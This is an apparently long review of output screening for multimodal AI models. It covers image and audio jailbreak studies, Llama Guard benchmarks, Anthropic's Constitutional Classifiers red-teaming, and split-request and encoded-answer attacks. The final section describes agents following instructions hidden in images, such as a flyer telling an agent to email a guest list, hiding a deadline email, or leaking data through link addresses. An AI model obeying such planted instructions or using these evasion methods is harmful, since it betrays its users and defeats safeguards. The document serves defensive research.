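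By default, the judging step includes the image along with the typed request and the answer, so it works as an exchange classifier. Gou and colleagues also tested whether the image makes a difference. They had five models classify 1,000 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, half of them harmful according to GPT-4 and a manual check. LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B were right more than 95 percent of the time, and accuracy stayed high with or without the image.

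Adding a picture had little effect on how the same models judged written answers, but it made most of them much worse at refusing harmful requests. Gou and colleagues used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed requests, each with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need. Four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20 percent of the time with the picture, while all five did so nearly 100 percent of the time without it. This difference is some of the best evidence for relying on a later check of the text, although the harm in these answers was apparently plain enough to recognize without the picture.

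On eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B as follows:

- from 85.0 to 95.4 percent for generated pictures
- from 48.1 to 90.3 percent for words in a picture
- from 48.8 to 86.4 percent for generated pictures with words.

(The paper prints starting averages of 31.7 and 32.1 percent for the last two, but its category figures average 48.1 and 48.8, which also match the gains it states.)

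These results imply that about 31, 19 and 27 percent of harmful answers survived, the same order as for MLLM-Protector. Both methods also had trouble with pornography requests in captioned pictures, where about 79 percent of harmful answers survived in each experiment. Because the methods are so different, the difficulty may come more from the answers themselves, or from what the GPT judges count as harmful, than from the training of one detector.

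ECSO's gains depend on more than its judging step. A harmful answer can remain because the model judged it safe or because the second attempt was also harmful. The added wording, which asks for a harmless and ethical answer, also helps. With ECSO, answers to all three kinds of image request were harmless more often than answers to typed requests were without it (81.9 percent), and Gou and colleagues attribute this to the added wording.

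### Screening the request or the answer

Chi and colleagues compared an answer screen with an input screen, which neither of these experiments does. They used Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's screen for conversations about images. It can classify the image and typed request before the model responds, or serve as an exchange classifier that also reads the image.

On Meta's internal test set, the screen caught 62.3 percent of harmful requests and 91.6 percent of harmful answers. Its false positive rate was 5.2 percent for requests and 1.6 percent for answers. Chi and colleagues attribute the better results on answers to ambiguity in the requests. If a user uploads a picture of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the request may be harmless or harmful depending on which object the user means, and the answer often makes this clear.

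The screen's training probably contributed too. Meta trained it on 40,034 examples for classifying answers and 22,500 for classifying requests. Chi and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4o, a general model without this training. Like Meta's screen, GPT-4o had a much lower false positive rate for answers than for requests (24.3 against 48.5 percent), but it caught a slightly smaller share of harmful answers than of harmful requests (78.8 against 84.3 percent), whereas Meta's screen caught a larger share. GPT-4o sometimes refused to classify an item, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as "unsafe", which makes its figures harder to interpret.

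Besides the attack with altered pixels, Chi and colleagues tested a text attack on conversations without images. They used a program to find a string of text that made the screen more likely to classify the conversation as safe, and added that string to the request or the answer.

| Conversations (100 harmful ones in each set) | Harmful requests missed | Harmful answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| With images, no attack | 21% | 6% |
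| With images, pixels changed slightly | 70% | 22% |
| With images, pixels changed without limit | 82% | 27% |
| Text only, no attack | 4% | 16% |
| Text only, string added to the request | 72% | 30% |
| Text only, string added to the answer | not tested | 75% |

A slight change here means that each color value moves by at most 8 on a scale of 255, which leaves the picture's content recognizable.

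Altered pixels can change the verdict on an answer only because the classifier reads the image, so the increase in missed answers from 6 to 27 percent is a drawback of including the image. Including it also lets the classifier judge answers that make sense only with the image, but this test does not measure how often that helps.

On the text-only set without an attack, however, the screen missed 16 percent of harmful answers and only 4 percent of harmful requests. With 100 conversations, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. A typed request usually states what the user wants, so it may be easier to classify than a long answer. If so, screening answers is better mainly when the request is in a picture.

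All of these numbers have serious limitations. The two sets of 100 conversations are small, and the screen's miss rate for unaltered image requests was 21 percent in one of them but 38 percent on the full internal test. The attacker had complete access to the screen, because Meta published it, and knew what the harmful answer would say. Chi and colleagues reasonably consider the results an upper bound on the screen's vulnerability in practice. A real attacker would also need the model to comply with the request, and an image that fools both is presumably harder to make than one that fools only the screen. The same kind of access can also be used against innocent users. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that image-reading screens blocked ordinary requests containing them, with success rates of up to 84 percent.

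### Lower scores on newer tests

Llama Guard 3 Vision's catch rate of 91.6 percent has not held up on other test sets. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's model card for a later screen (also published by NVIDIA), gives results on a newer internal test of answers. For conversations with a single image, Llama Guard 4 caught 41 percent of harmful answers, with a false positive rate of 9 percent. Meta reports that this catch rate is 10 percentage points higher than Llama Guard 3 Vision's, so the older screen must have caught about 31 percent.

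In the same company's tests of the same screen, the share of harmful answers missed thus rose from 8 percent to about 69 percent. The newer test presumably contains harder answers or defines harm differently. Images alone don't seem to explain the increase. Llama Guard 4 caught 69 percent of harmful answers in English text conversations and 43 percent in other languages, but 61 percent in conversations with several images. Conversations with several images were also easier to judge than conversations with one, which is odd if images make answers hard to judge.

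Independent tests usually report an F1 score instead of a catch rate. This combines precision, the share of flagged items that are really harmful, with recall, another name for the catch rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score depends on what share of the test items are harmful. For example, a useless screen that flags everything scores 67 percent if half the items are harmful and 40 percent if a quarter are.

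*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested screens on SPA-VL, a set of 3,282 conversations about images. Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 score on answers was 41, compared with 94 on Meta's first internal test. A smaller share of harmful answers can't plausibly explain the gap, because at the catch rate and false positive rate that Chi and colleagues reported, the score would fall that low only if fewer than 1 in 100 answers were harmful. The larger version of Liu, Zhai and colleagues' own screen, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, scored 73.

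Every image-reading screen in their comparison scored lower on answers than on requests. The larger GuardReasoner-VL, for example, scored 73 on answers and 86 on requests. The share of harmful items may differ between the two tasks, so we can't tell from these scores alone which task the screens did better on, or whether the results contradict Chi and colleagues' apparently opposite finding.

Comparing a screen's scores on answers to image requests and typed requests is also difficult. GuardReasoner-VL's larger version averaged 79 on five sets of answers to typed requests, against 73 on SPA-VL's answers to image requests. But its scores on the five typed sets ranged from 66 to 93, so its SPA-VL score is well within that range. Laboratories also get different results from the same screen. *GuardReasoner-Omni* reports a score of 63 for this version on the SPA-VL answers, 10 points lower than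 Liu and colleagues did. That gap is larger than the 6-point difference between typed and image requests, so the difference is not very meaningful.

### The missing test of text-only screens

Liu and colleagues list all 16 text-only screens in their comparison at exactly 0.00 on SPA-VL. One of these screens averaged 81 on the answers to typed requests, higher than any image-reading screen they compared. If the argument for output screening is right, a text-only screen should be able to judge most SPA-VL answers, because they are text.

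It is very unlikely that 16 different screens each missed every harmful answer in thousands of conversations. Liu and colleagues seem to have assigned the zeros because the screens cannot read images. *GuardReasoner-Omni* puts a dash instead of a zero for two of these screens, which seems more appropriate. Running the screens on the written answers would take little effort and would test the argument more directly than anything else in either paper.

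Na (2026) provides some indirect evidence in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a preprint that presents a screen called ResponseGuard. Na argues that an answer usually contains explicit evidence of its own harm, so a screen can classify it without a long chain of reasoning. ResponseGuard reads the image, the request and the answer, and gives a verdict in 68 milliseconds, compared with about 10 seconds for the smaller version of GuardReasoner-VL on the same hardware. The two had almost the same F1 score on the SPA-VL answers (71.6 and 71.2), and ResponseGuard was slightly ahead on answers to typed requests.

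Na also measured how much of GuardReasoner-VL's attention falls on the image when it gives its verdict. Attention is a set of weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation. About 6 percent of the weight fell on the image, compared with 47 percent under an even spread over the input. Na cautions that low attention does not prove that the screen does not use the image. Still, the result fits Chi and colleagues' finding that altering the image changed relatively few of Llama Guard 3 Vision's verdicts on answers. Screens that can read images may already be judging answers mostly as text.

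Images mainly caused ResponseGuard to raise more false alarms. Its average precision fell from 82 percent on text to 68 percent on tests with images, while its recall fell only from 87 to 82 percent. These averages include tests of requests as well as answers, so they don't show how many of the extra false alarms would remain if a screen read only answers.

False alarms are also the main obstacle to using such screens on live traffic. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence of an answer, to stop harmful answers before the model finished them. It interrupted 95 percent of harmful answers, typically after 7 percent of the text, but also 28.5 percent of harmless ones, which is too many for a public service. Some screens miss far more harmful answers when they are adjusted to raise fewer false alarms. When Na limited GuardReasoner-VL to a false positive rate of 1 percent, it kept only about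 a tenth of its recall. A screen with a good F1 score can therefore catch very few harmful answers at the low false positive rate a developer needs.

### What happens after a screen flags an answer

An experiment in *Agentic Moderation* (Ren, Dras and Naseem, 2025) seems to contradict the results of MLLM-Protector. It compared an input check with a critic that reads the model's answer. If the critic finds a problem, it describes what to fix and the model answers again. The experiment tested four models on 100 requests from each of five sets.

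For LLaVA-1.5, the critic reduced attack success from 37 to 2 percent on AdvBench, a set of typed requests, and from 69 to 39 percent on MM-SafetyBench. The input check lowered the MM-SafetyBench rate only to 58 percent. But on FigStep, attack success rose from 66 to 77 percent with the critic and to 76 percent with the input check. MLLM-Protector had removed over 90 percent of the harmful answers that LLaVA-7B gave on the same benchmark.

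The difference may come from what happens after the screen flags an answer. MLLM-Protector has a separate model write the replacement without the image, and ECSO removes the image before its second attempt. The critic sends the task back to the model that produced the harmful answer, presumably with the same image. If the printed words caused the model to comply the first time, they may do so again, even if the critic's advice is good. Blocking the answer would avoid this problem.

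There is good reason not to rely heavily on these figures. Ren and colleagues define three outcomes (a harmful answer, a refusal, or a failure to follow the instructions) whose rates should total 100 percent. For LLaVA-1.5 on AdvBench without any safeguard, they report 37, 95 and 2 percent, a total of 134. If the refusal rate is right, attack success was at most 5 percent, and the critic's most impressive result almost disappears. The baseline figures for FigStep and MM-SafetyBench also total more than 100 percent.

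### Spoken requests

There is much less evidence on output screening for spoken requests, because few tests measure how many harmful answers the screen catches. Some studies that appear relevant measure something else.

Even the results for screening answers in *GuardReasoner-Omni* include no spoken requests. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reviews the field and compares attacks and defenses on ten open models. It describes the research as partially disconnected. Some researchers turn text jailbreaks into speech, others manipulate the sound itself, and others work on defenses.

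*AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports a test of Llama Guard 3, a text screen that reads the request and answer together. In one setting, the screen had high accuracy but also a high false positive rate. In another, it caught nothing, but the only objectionable content was a single swear word, so that result doesn't show whether the screen would catch an answer containing dangerous instructions.

*AEGIS* (2026) tests a defense that uses a model's internal signals to detect harmful audio requests. The experiment covers six models and 3,800 test items from three benchmarks, with altered sound, several languages, and conversations with more than one speaker. Its main measure is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 classifies as unsafe.

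Judging answers with Llama Guard 3 is a convenient way to compare defenses, but it can't measure how well the answer screen itself works. If Llama Guard 3 misses a harmful answer, the experiment counts that answer as safe. A developer who used Llama Guard 3 to block answers would get a perfect score, even if many harmful answers still reached users.

Researchers could make the missing measurement without new attacks. To estimate Llama Guard 3's miss rate, they could have people read a sample of the answers it passed as safe and count the harmful ones. They could then type the same requests and repeat the count. Transcripts would be enough for requests that depend only on the words, but not for those that depend on tone, background sound, or several people talking at once.

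## Red-teaming with partial and encoded answers

Most tests in the previous section gave a screen a fixed set of requests and finished answers. But a public chat service usually displays an answer while the model is still writing it, and a user whose request fails can change it and try again. Much of the published evidence on both problems comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has paid people to attack its own screens. Its main results do not separate requests in pictures from typed ones, but they show how well output screening works against people trying to defeat it.

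### Judging an unfinished answer

A screen that works during generation scores each growing prefix of the answer: the first token, the first two, and so on. It stops the model when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a screen estimates the probability that an answer will turn out to be instructions for a paper airplane, with these invented scores:

| Latest sentence of the answer | Score |
|---|---|
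| Take a sheet of paper. | 0.05 |
| Fold it in half lengthwise and open it again. | 0.20 |
| Fold the top corners in to the crease. | 0.60 |
| Fold the slanted edges in to the crease. | 0.85 |
| Fold it in half and bend down the wings. | 0.99 |

A threshold of 0.5 stops the answer at the third sentence, but it also stops some instructions for envelopes and paper hats. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lets those instructions through, but the user then gets four of the five steps before the answer stops. Better training can make the scores rise sooner, but only up to a point, because a permitted answer and a forbidden one may begin with the same words.

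*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on a commercial developer's screen, describes two errors that are possible only when a screen reads an answer before it is finished. The screen can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop one only after the user has seen harmful text. A service can avoid both by holding back the whole answer until the screen has read it, but then the user has to wait. Displaying the text a few sentences behind the model would presumably recover part of the benefit with a shorter wait. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming screens block too many harmless answers on sensitive subjects and do worse against jailbreaks because they cannot see the rest of the answer.

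Some published results seem to avoid this dilemma, but a screen can also stop an answer early by guessing. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that its Streaming Content Monitor scored above 95 percent, about as well as screens that read complete answers, after reading only the first 18 percent of an answer on average. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), which presents a competing screen, people marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers. Two streaming screens, including a version of the Streaming Content Monitor, tended to stop answers before that token.

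Lenin and colleagues found that 98 percent of the harmful answers in their first set of training data were harmful from the first token. A screen that reads both the request and the answer can do well on such data by judging only the request. To test for this, they used pairs in which the same request had one safe and one harmful answer. A screen trained on the ordinary data classified both answers correctly in only 13.9 percent of the pairs, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

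They then trained the screen further on 106,043 answers designed to correct this habit. About half of the harmful answers turned harmful partway through. Averaging the old and new versions of the screen raised its mean F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38 percent of its false positives. The original fault is serious for requests in pictures, because an output screen that really judges the request has lost the main advantage of output screening.

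### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic built to protect Claude, one that reads the input and one that reads only the output. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and automated tools vary them by translating, paraphrasing and adding known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains both classifiers on the results.

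At each token t, the output classifier estimates the probability p_t that the complete answer will be harmful, based on only the beginning of the answer. The training penalty at that token is −log p_t if the complete answer is harmful and −log(1 − p_t) if it is harmless. If one in five training answers with a certain beginning turns out to be harmful, the average penalty at the end of that beginning is lowest when p_t = 0.2. The classifier therefore learns to forecast harm, and the threshold sets how high p_t must be before the service stops the answer.

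A service can't take back a decision to stop, so an alarm at the third token matters even if the score falls at the fourth. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues gradually changed the estimate during training from the current score to the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s₁, …, s_t)

Here s_t is the classifier's score, between 0 and 1, for the text up to token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Using the highest score improved performance, but using it from the start could make training unstable.

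To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs programs paying outsiders to find security flaws. They estimate that 183 actively took part. The red-teamers had to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the great majority of questions in a field. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a successful report could earn up to $15,000.

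An unguarded model first answered the questions, and a language model listed the details that those answers usually contained. A red-teamer's answer passed if it earned at least half the points of an average unguarded answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours, and they submitted 113 reports. None had ten passing answers, and nine had more than six. When answers had to match the full detail of the unguarded model to pass, no report had more than five passing answers.

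These numbers need a large qualification because the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for any public service. There were also errors in the other direction. The most successful reports mainly exploited the grading, either by asking a milder version of the question or by producing answers that scored points through their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers would have been much less useful than their scores suggest.

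They also measured how much each safeguard contributed, using a random tenth of the red-teamers' requests. With ordinary safety training alone, the model gave a passing answer to about 14 percent of them. An input classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the harmful answers that had got past the other two safeguards, which is a rare direct estimate of the last term in the leak formula from the first section.

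Anthropic then built a more practical version, with a constitution about chemical weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that this version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 percent. The version also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 percent.

Most of that test judged complete answers, so Sharma and colleagues checked separately whether the classifier would have stopped the answers in time. They cut each answer off at the token where the score first crossed the threshold and had a language model judge what was left. In 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, or 1.17 percent, the remaining text was already harmful. The system failed to block another 3.3 percent of attempts, so counting late stops as failures brings the total to at most 4.5 percent. The check treats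 each attempt separately, and someone who pieced together the beginnings of several answers might learn more.

One result from tests with disguised text is especially relevant to requests in pictures. Sharma and colleagues held back some kinds of disguise from the training data and tested the input and output classifiers on them. The output classifier did better on the held-back attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers give two likely reasons. The output classifier may recognize the answer even when the request is disguised in a way that is new to the input classifier. Some of the held-back attacks also made the model write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. The first reason is also the general argument for output screening, and it should apply to a photographed request as long as the model answers in plain words.

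A public challenge followed, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions only one universal jailbreak from the bounty program on the first-generation classifiers, possibly because it uses a stricter definition or counts differently.

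A screen is also useful only if the service acts on its results. In the first round of red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues traced an apparent universal jailbreak in one report to a programming error, which let the service keep sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

### Split requests and disguised answers

After further testing, Cunningham and colleagues identified two general weaknesses in this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and the model puts them together, so the input classifier has no complete request to recognize. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to encode its answer, as in the riddle about hydrochloric acid. Red-teamers often had to combine the two attacks.

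A reconstruction attack hides a harmful request from an input classifier, roughly as a photograph hides one from a text filter. If the model then answered plainly, the output classifier would still have a good chance of catching the answer. Obfuscating the answer is the greater threat to output screening, and it is the practical counterpart of the proofs about codes.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which they expected to help with both attacks. A model that reassembles a scattered request often does so visibly at the start of its answer, and a substituted word is easier to interpret beside the instruction that introduced it. They did this without any special training, by keeping their standard input classifier running as the model wrote.

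Red-teamers then had to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons as in the first test. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The following table includes two later systems as well:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries from red-teamers | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
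|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output-only classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the separate classifiers, but it is based on only two vulnerabilities. If both systems had the same rate, and each vulnerability was equally likely to turn up at any query, the exchange classifier would have 2 or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. Pooling all three systems that use exchange classifiers gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that favorable to them about one time in 22. This is better evidence, but the later tests changed some of the questions, the rewards and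 the classifiers.

The first two systems also differ in other ways. The exchange classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, while the old output classifier was a smaller model, so the new one may have done better partly because it was larger. It also cost about 50 percent more to run. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, and the older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the choice of guarded model mattered much, since the earlier work suggests that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

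Both systems' thresholds were set to refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so the exchange classifier did not win simply by blocking more. Red-teamers also needed more time to break it. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions at half the unguarded model's detail, and these took 27 hours to find on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

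Reading the request probably helped, if only because the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues describe depend on the request for their meaning. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much it helped. Testing the same model on the answer alone and on the full exchange would separate the effect of context from that of model size.

### From the two-stage system to the production system

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes about 10 percent to the larger one. The small classifier can produce many false positives because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal. This two-stage system had almost exactly the same vulnerability rate as the single exchange classifier and used less than a fifth of the computation.

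No attack found through the bounty program got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The program had missed these attacks despite hundreds of thousands of queries. The production system has faced fewer queries, so it could also have universal jailbreaks that testing has missed.

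The production system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the guarded model's own internal vectors. The probe adds very little computation because the model has to compute those vectors anyway. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

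The probe needs a different training penalty because of the prefix problem. Under an ordinary penalty, a harmless opening that leads to harm in half of the training examples would get a score of 0.5. The penalty used for the probe gives each token a weight proportional to

exp(z_t / τ)

where z_t is the probe's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a constant that Cunningham and colleagues set to 1. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. If the opening of a harmful answer has a raw score of −3 and the harmful part has a score of 3, a token in the harmful part counts e⁶, or about 400, times as much. The probe therefore pays almost no penalty for calling the opening harmless. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer, on the other hand, gets a large weight and a large penalty.

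Averaging over 16 tokens prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm, but Lenin and colleagues warn that rules of this kind, which require a long run of high scores, will miss a harmful answer of only a few words. Their own screen stops an answer after one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Missing short answers probably matters less to Anthropic, whose main concern is long, detailed technical help.

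When the probe's score is high enough, a larger exchange classifier reads the conversation, and the final score combines both of their scores. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of traffic. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

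*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87 percent drop in the refusal rate, from the 0.38 percent that Sharma and colleagues measured for the original system to 0.05 percent. Compared with the newer implementation of the old design in the table, the rate is about a third lower, at 0.050 percent against 0.073 percent. The two intermediate systems refused even fewer requests. The production system's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute.

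Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes slower monitors that supplement real-time screens by reading conversations afterwards. Because these monitors don't have to keep up with the model, they can use more computation. They can't withdraw an answer, but they can reveal a new jailbreak, which Anthropic can then use for training. In one test described in the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, training on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11 to 0.53 percent. The share of harmless biology questions that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent on one demanding set.

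Anthropic can also move the threshold. In a 2026 post on the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of mostly harmless uses that it blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. It made this margin larger than for earlier models. Cybersecurity requests are hard to judge because a security tester and a criminal may want the same text, and the difference is who is asking and with whose permission. A classifier that reads the whole exchange has more information than one that reads only the answer, but a user can lie about permission.

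### The price of a disguise

Disguising an answer makes the model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of them correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3 and 49 percent under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer.

Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right. The first attack removed about 85 percent of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half. Even the smaller loss would be a serious handicap for someone following a long procedure, who needs many correct answers in a row and usually can't tell which ones are wrong.

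Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless find the results concerning. The two attacks reduce the model's performance by such different amounts that attackers can probably find others that reduce it less and still get past the classifiers. Neither attack used a disguise whose meaning depends on the request. An output-only screen is least able to handle that kind of disguise, and how much it would reduce performance is unknown. The measurements also come from a model released in May 2025, and a more capable model might lose less performance.

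The red-teaming results offer another measure, but a weak one. In the public challenge, passing jailbreak answers earned 4.8 points on average across the eight questions, and answers from an unguarded model earned 7.0. Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, although on one question the jailbreak answers scored slightly better (4.8 against 4.4). More importantly, red-teamers moved on as soon as an answer passed. Their scores were close to the passing marks, which averaged 4.4, so they show how much detail the challenge required but are weak evidence of how much an attacker could have extracted.

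Anthropic also tested whether a jailbreak was useful in practice. In a trial from the same report, 24 people with scientific training but no background in biology wrote plans for acquiring a dangerous virus. One group had only internet search, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet search group, and the unguarded model group did significantly better than both.

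This trial is more persuasive than a multiple-choice test because it measures what people could do with the answers. But each group had only eight members, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Anthropic also gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. The trial tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks would do as badly.

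The 2026 post on Claude Fable 5 applies the same consideration in a draft scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Getting past a screen is not enough for a high rating on this scale. A jailbreak scores lower if its output is unreliable and an expert has to pick out the usable parts, and one that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating.

A photograph of a question carries no comparable price, because the model can still answer in its usual words.

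### Answers that depend on the picture

An image can supply part of an answer's meaning. If a user photographs several containers and the model replies "Heat the second item with the third," a text-only screen can't distinguish cooking advice from something dangerous.

Referring to items in a picture without naming them hides only part of an answer. The user already has the items but lacks the procedure, so the answer must still give the quantities, temperatures and order of steps in words. A long passage of precise laboratory instructions about "the second item" might look suspicious even without the names. However, Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers got models to replace the names of sensitive chemicals with harmless ones, which is much the same substitution. Multimodal models also routinely refer to objects in pictures, so this method may reduce accuracy far less than the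 disguises tested on GPQA Diamond, although nobody seems to have measured it on that benchmark.

A classifier that receives the picture can identify the second item and judge the answer. But its classification then depends on the form of the request, and an attacker can try to mislead it by altering the picture, as Chi and colleagues did with Llama Guard 3 Vision. The classifier might also learn to judge the picture instead of the answer, a visual version of the fault that Lenin and colleagues found.

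A developer can run both an output-only screen and a screen that reads the picture, and block an answer if either flags it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 100 harmful answers to requests with pictures, of which 80 make sense by themselves and 20 depend on the picture. The output-only screen catches 90 percent of the 80 and none of the 20. The screen that reads the picture catches 90 percent of both kinds, but only 50 percent if the attacker has altered the picture.

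| Screen | Leaks with ordinary pictures | Leaks with altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Output-only | 28 | 28 |
| Picture-reading | 10 | 50 |
| Both | at most 10 | at most 18 |

The combination limits the damage from an altered picture because the output-only screen never receives the picture. It helps less against an attacker who knows about both screens. If all 100 answers depended on an altered picture, 50 would leak. Two screens that each block 0.05 percent of harmless answers could also block as much as 0.1 percent together. Cunningham and colleagues mention that an exchange classifier could work alongside an output-only classifier, but they tested it without an output-only classifier.

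Another approach is to use a linear probe, like the one in the production system, which reads the guarded model's internal vectors. In a multimodal model those vectors already carry information from the picture, so the developer would not need a second model to interpret it. An attacker would have to alter the picture so that the probe's score stayed low but the model still understood the picture well enough to answer. Anthropic argues in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that internal representations are harder to manipulate than a model's final output. That seems plausible, but it would need testing with altered pictures. The probe's score might also depend on the form of the request, because the same question might produce somewhat different vectors when it arrives as an image.

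### Whether red-teamers used images or audio

Sharma and colleagues say that some participants tried "text-in-image attacks", which put words in pictures, but their list of techniques does not mention audio. Their main results combine all techniques, with no separate success rate for pictures and no account of whether the input classifier could read them. We therefore can't tell whether the attacks with pictures failed because the output classifier caught the answers, because the model refused, or because few people tried them seriously.

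Cunningham and colleagues do not mention images or audio in their account of the red-teaming, so it is unclear whether their exchange classifier receives pictures that users upload. If it does not, it would miss a picture containing the key to a coded answer. Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, and it would also have to process the picture to catch an attempt made there.

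The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* describes an automated evaluation that comes closest to a test with images. Anthropic ran its classifiers on the Virology Capabilities Test, which its creators describe as multimodal, and the classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer in 72.3 percent of cases. The report does not say whether the classifiers received the images. The remaining 27.7 percent is not a miss rate, because the test leaves out some clearly hazardous information and Anthropic did not expect to block every question.

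## Tests of agents that follow instructions hidden in images

In the tests so far, an attack succeeded when a model wrote something harmful. An agent can do harm without writing a single harmful sentence. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to summarize a caterer's flyer, which arrived as an image. A line at the foot of the flyer tells AI assistants to email the office's guest list to a certain address. The agent does so by giving the mail program this command:

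`send_email(to="events@example.com", subject="Guest list", attachment="guests.pdf")`

The agent then correctly tells the manager that the caterer offers three menus starting at $18 a head. If the manager had asked it to send the caterer the guest list, it would have written exactly the same command.

An output-only screen gives identical texts the same verdict, so it can't block the planted command without also blocking the wanted one. Blocking at random wouldn't help. If a screen blocks a fraction q of commands like this one, then for these commands

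miss rate + false positive rate = (1 − q) + q = 1

and a useful screen needs a total well below 1. People email documents all day, and few of those emails do any harm, so the only practical choice is q = 0, which lets every planted command through.

To do better, a screen needs information that isn't in the command. It could start with the user's task. The manager asked for a summary of the flyer, which doesn't require sending anything. But a vaguer request, such as "deal with the caterer", might well include sending a guest list. It would then help to know that the instruction came from the flyer and not from the manager. Even this isn't decisive, because agents often have good reason to follow instructions in a document, such as the directions on a form that the user wants filled in. If the task and the source leave doubt, that doubt matters more for an action that can't be undone, such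 as emailing a guest list to a stranger, than for a harmless one, such as writing a draft without sending it.

### Commands, links and summaries

The command to the mail program is a tool call, a request that an agent makes to other software. A text filter can apply fixed rules to tool calls, for example by allowing email only to addresses in the company directory. That rule would protect the guest list, but it would also stop the manager from writing to any new caterer.

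Such rules do nothing about harmful actions that look routine. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. An instruction in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A rule can't simply forbid marking messages as read, because any email assistant has to be able to do that.

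An agent's answer can also leak data. When someone opens a web link, the site's server receives the whole address, including anything added after the site's name. Some chat programs load the images in an answer automatically, so an image address can send data without anyone clicking it. An agent could leak the guests' names by adding them to an address in an otherwise ordinary summary.

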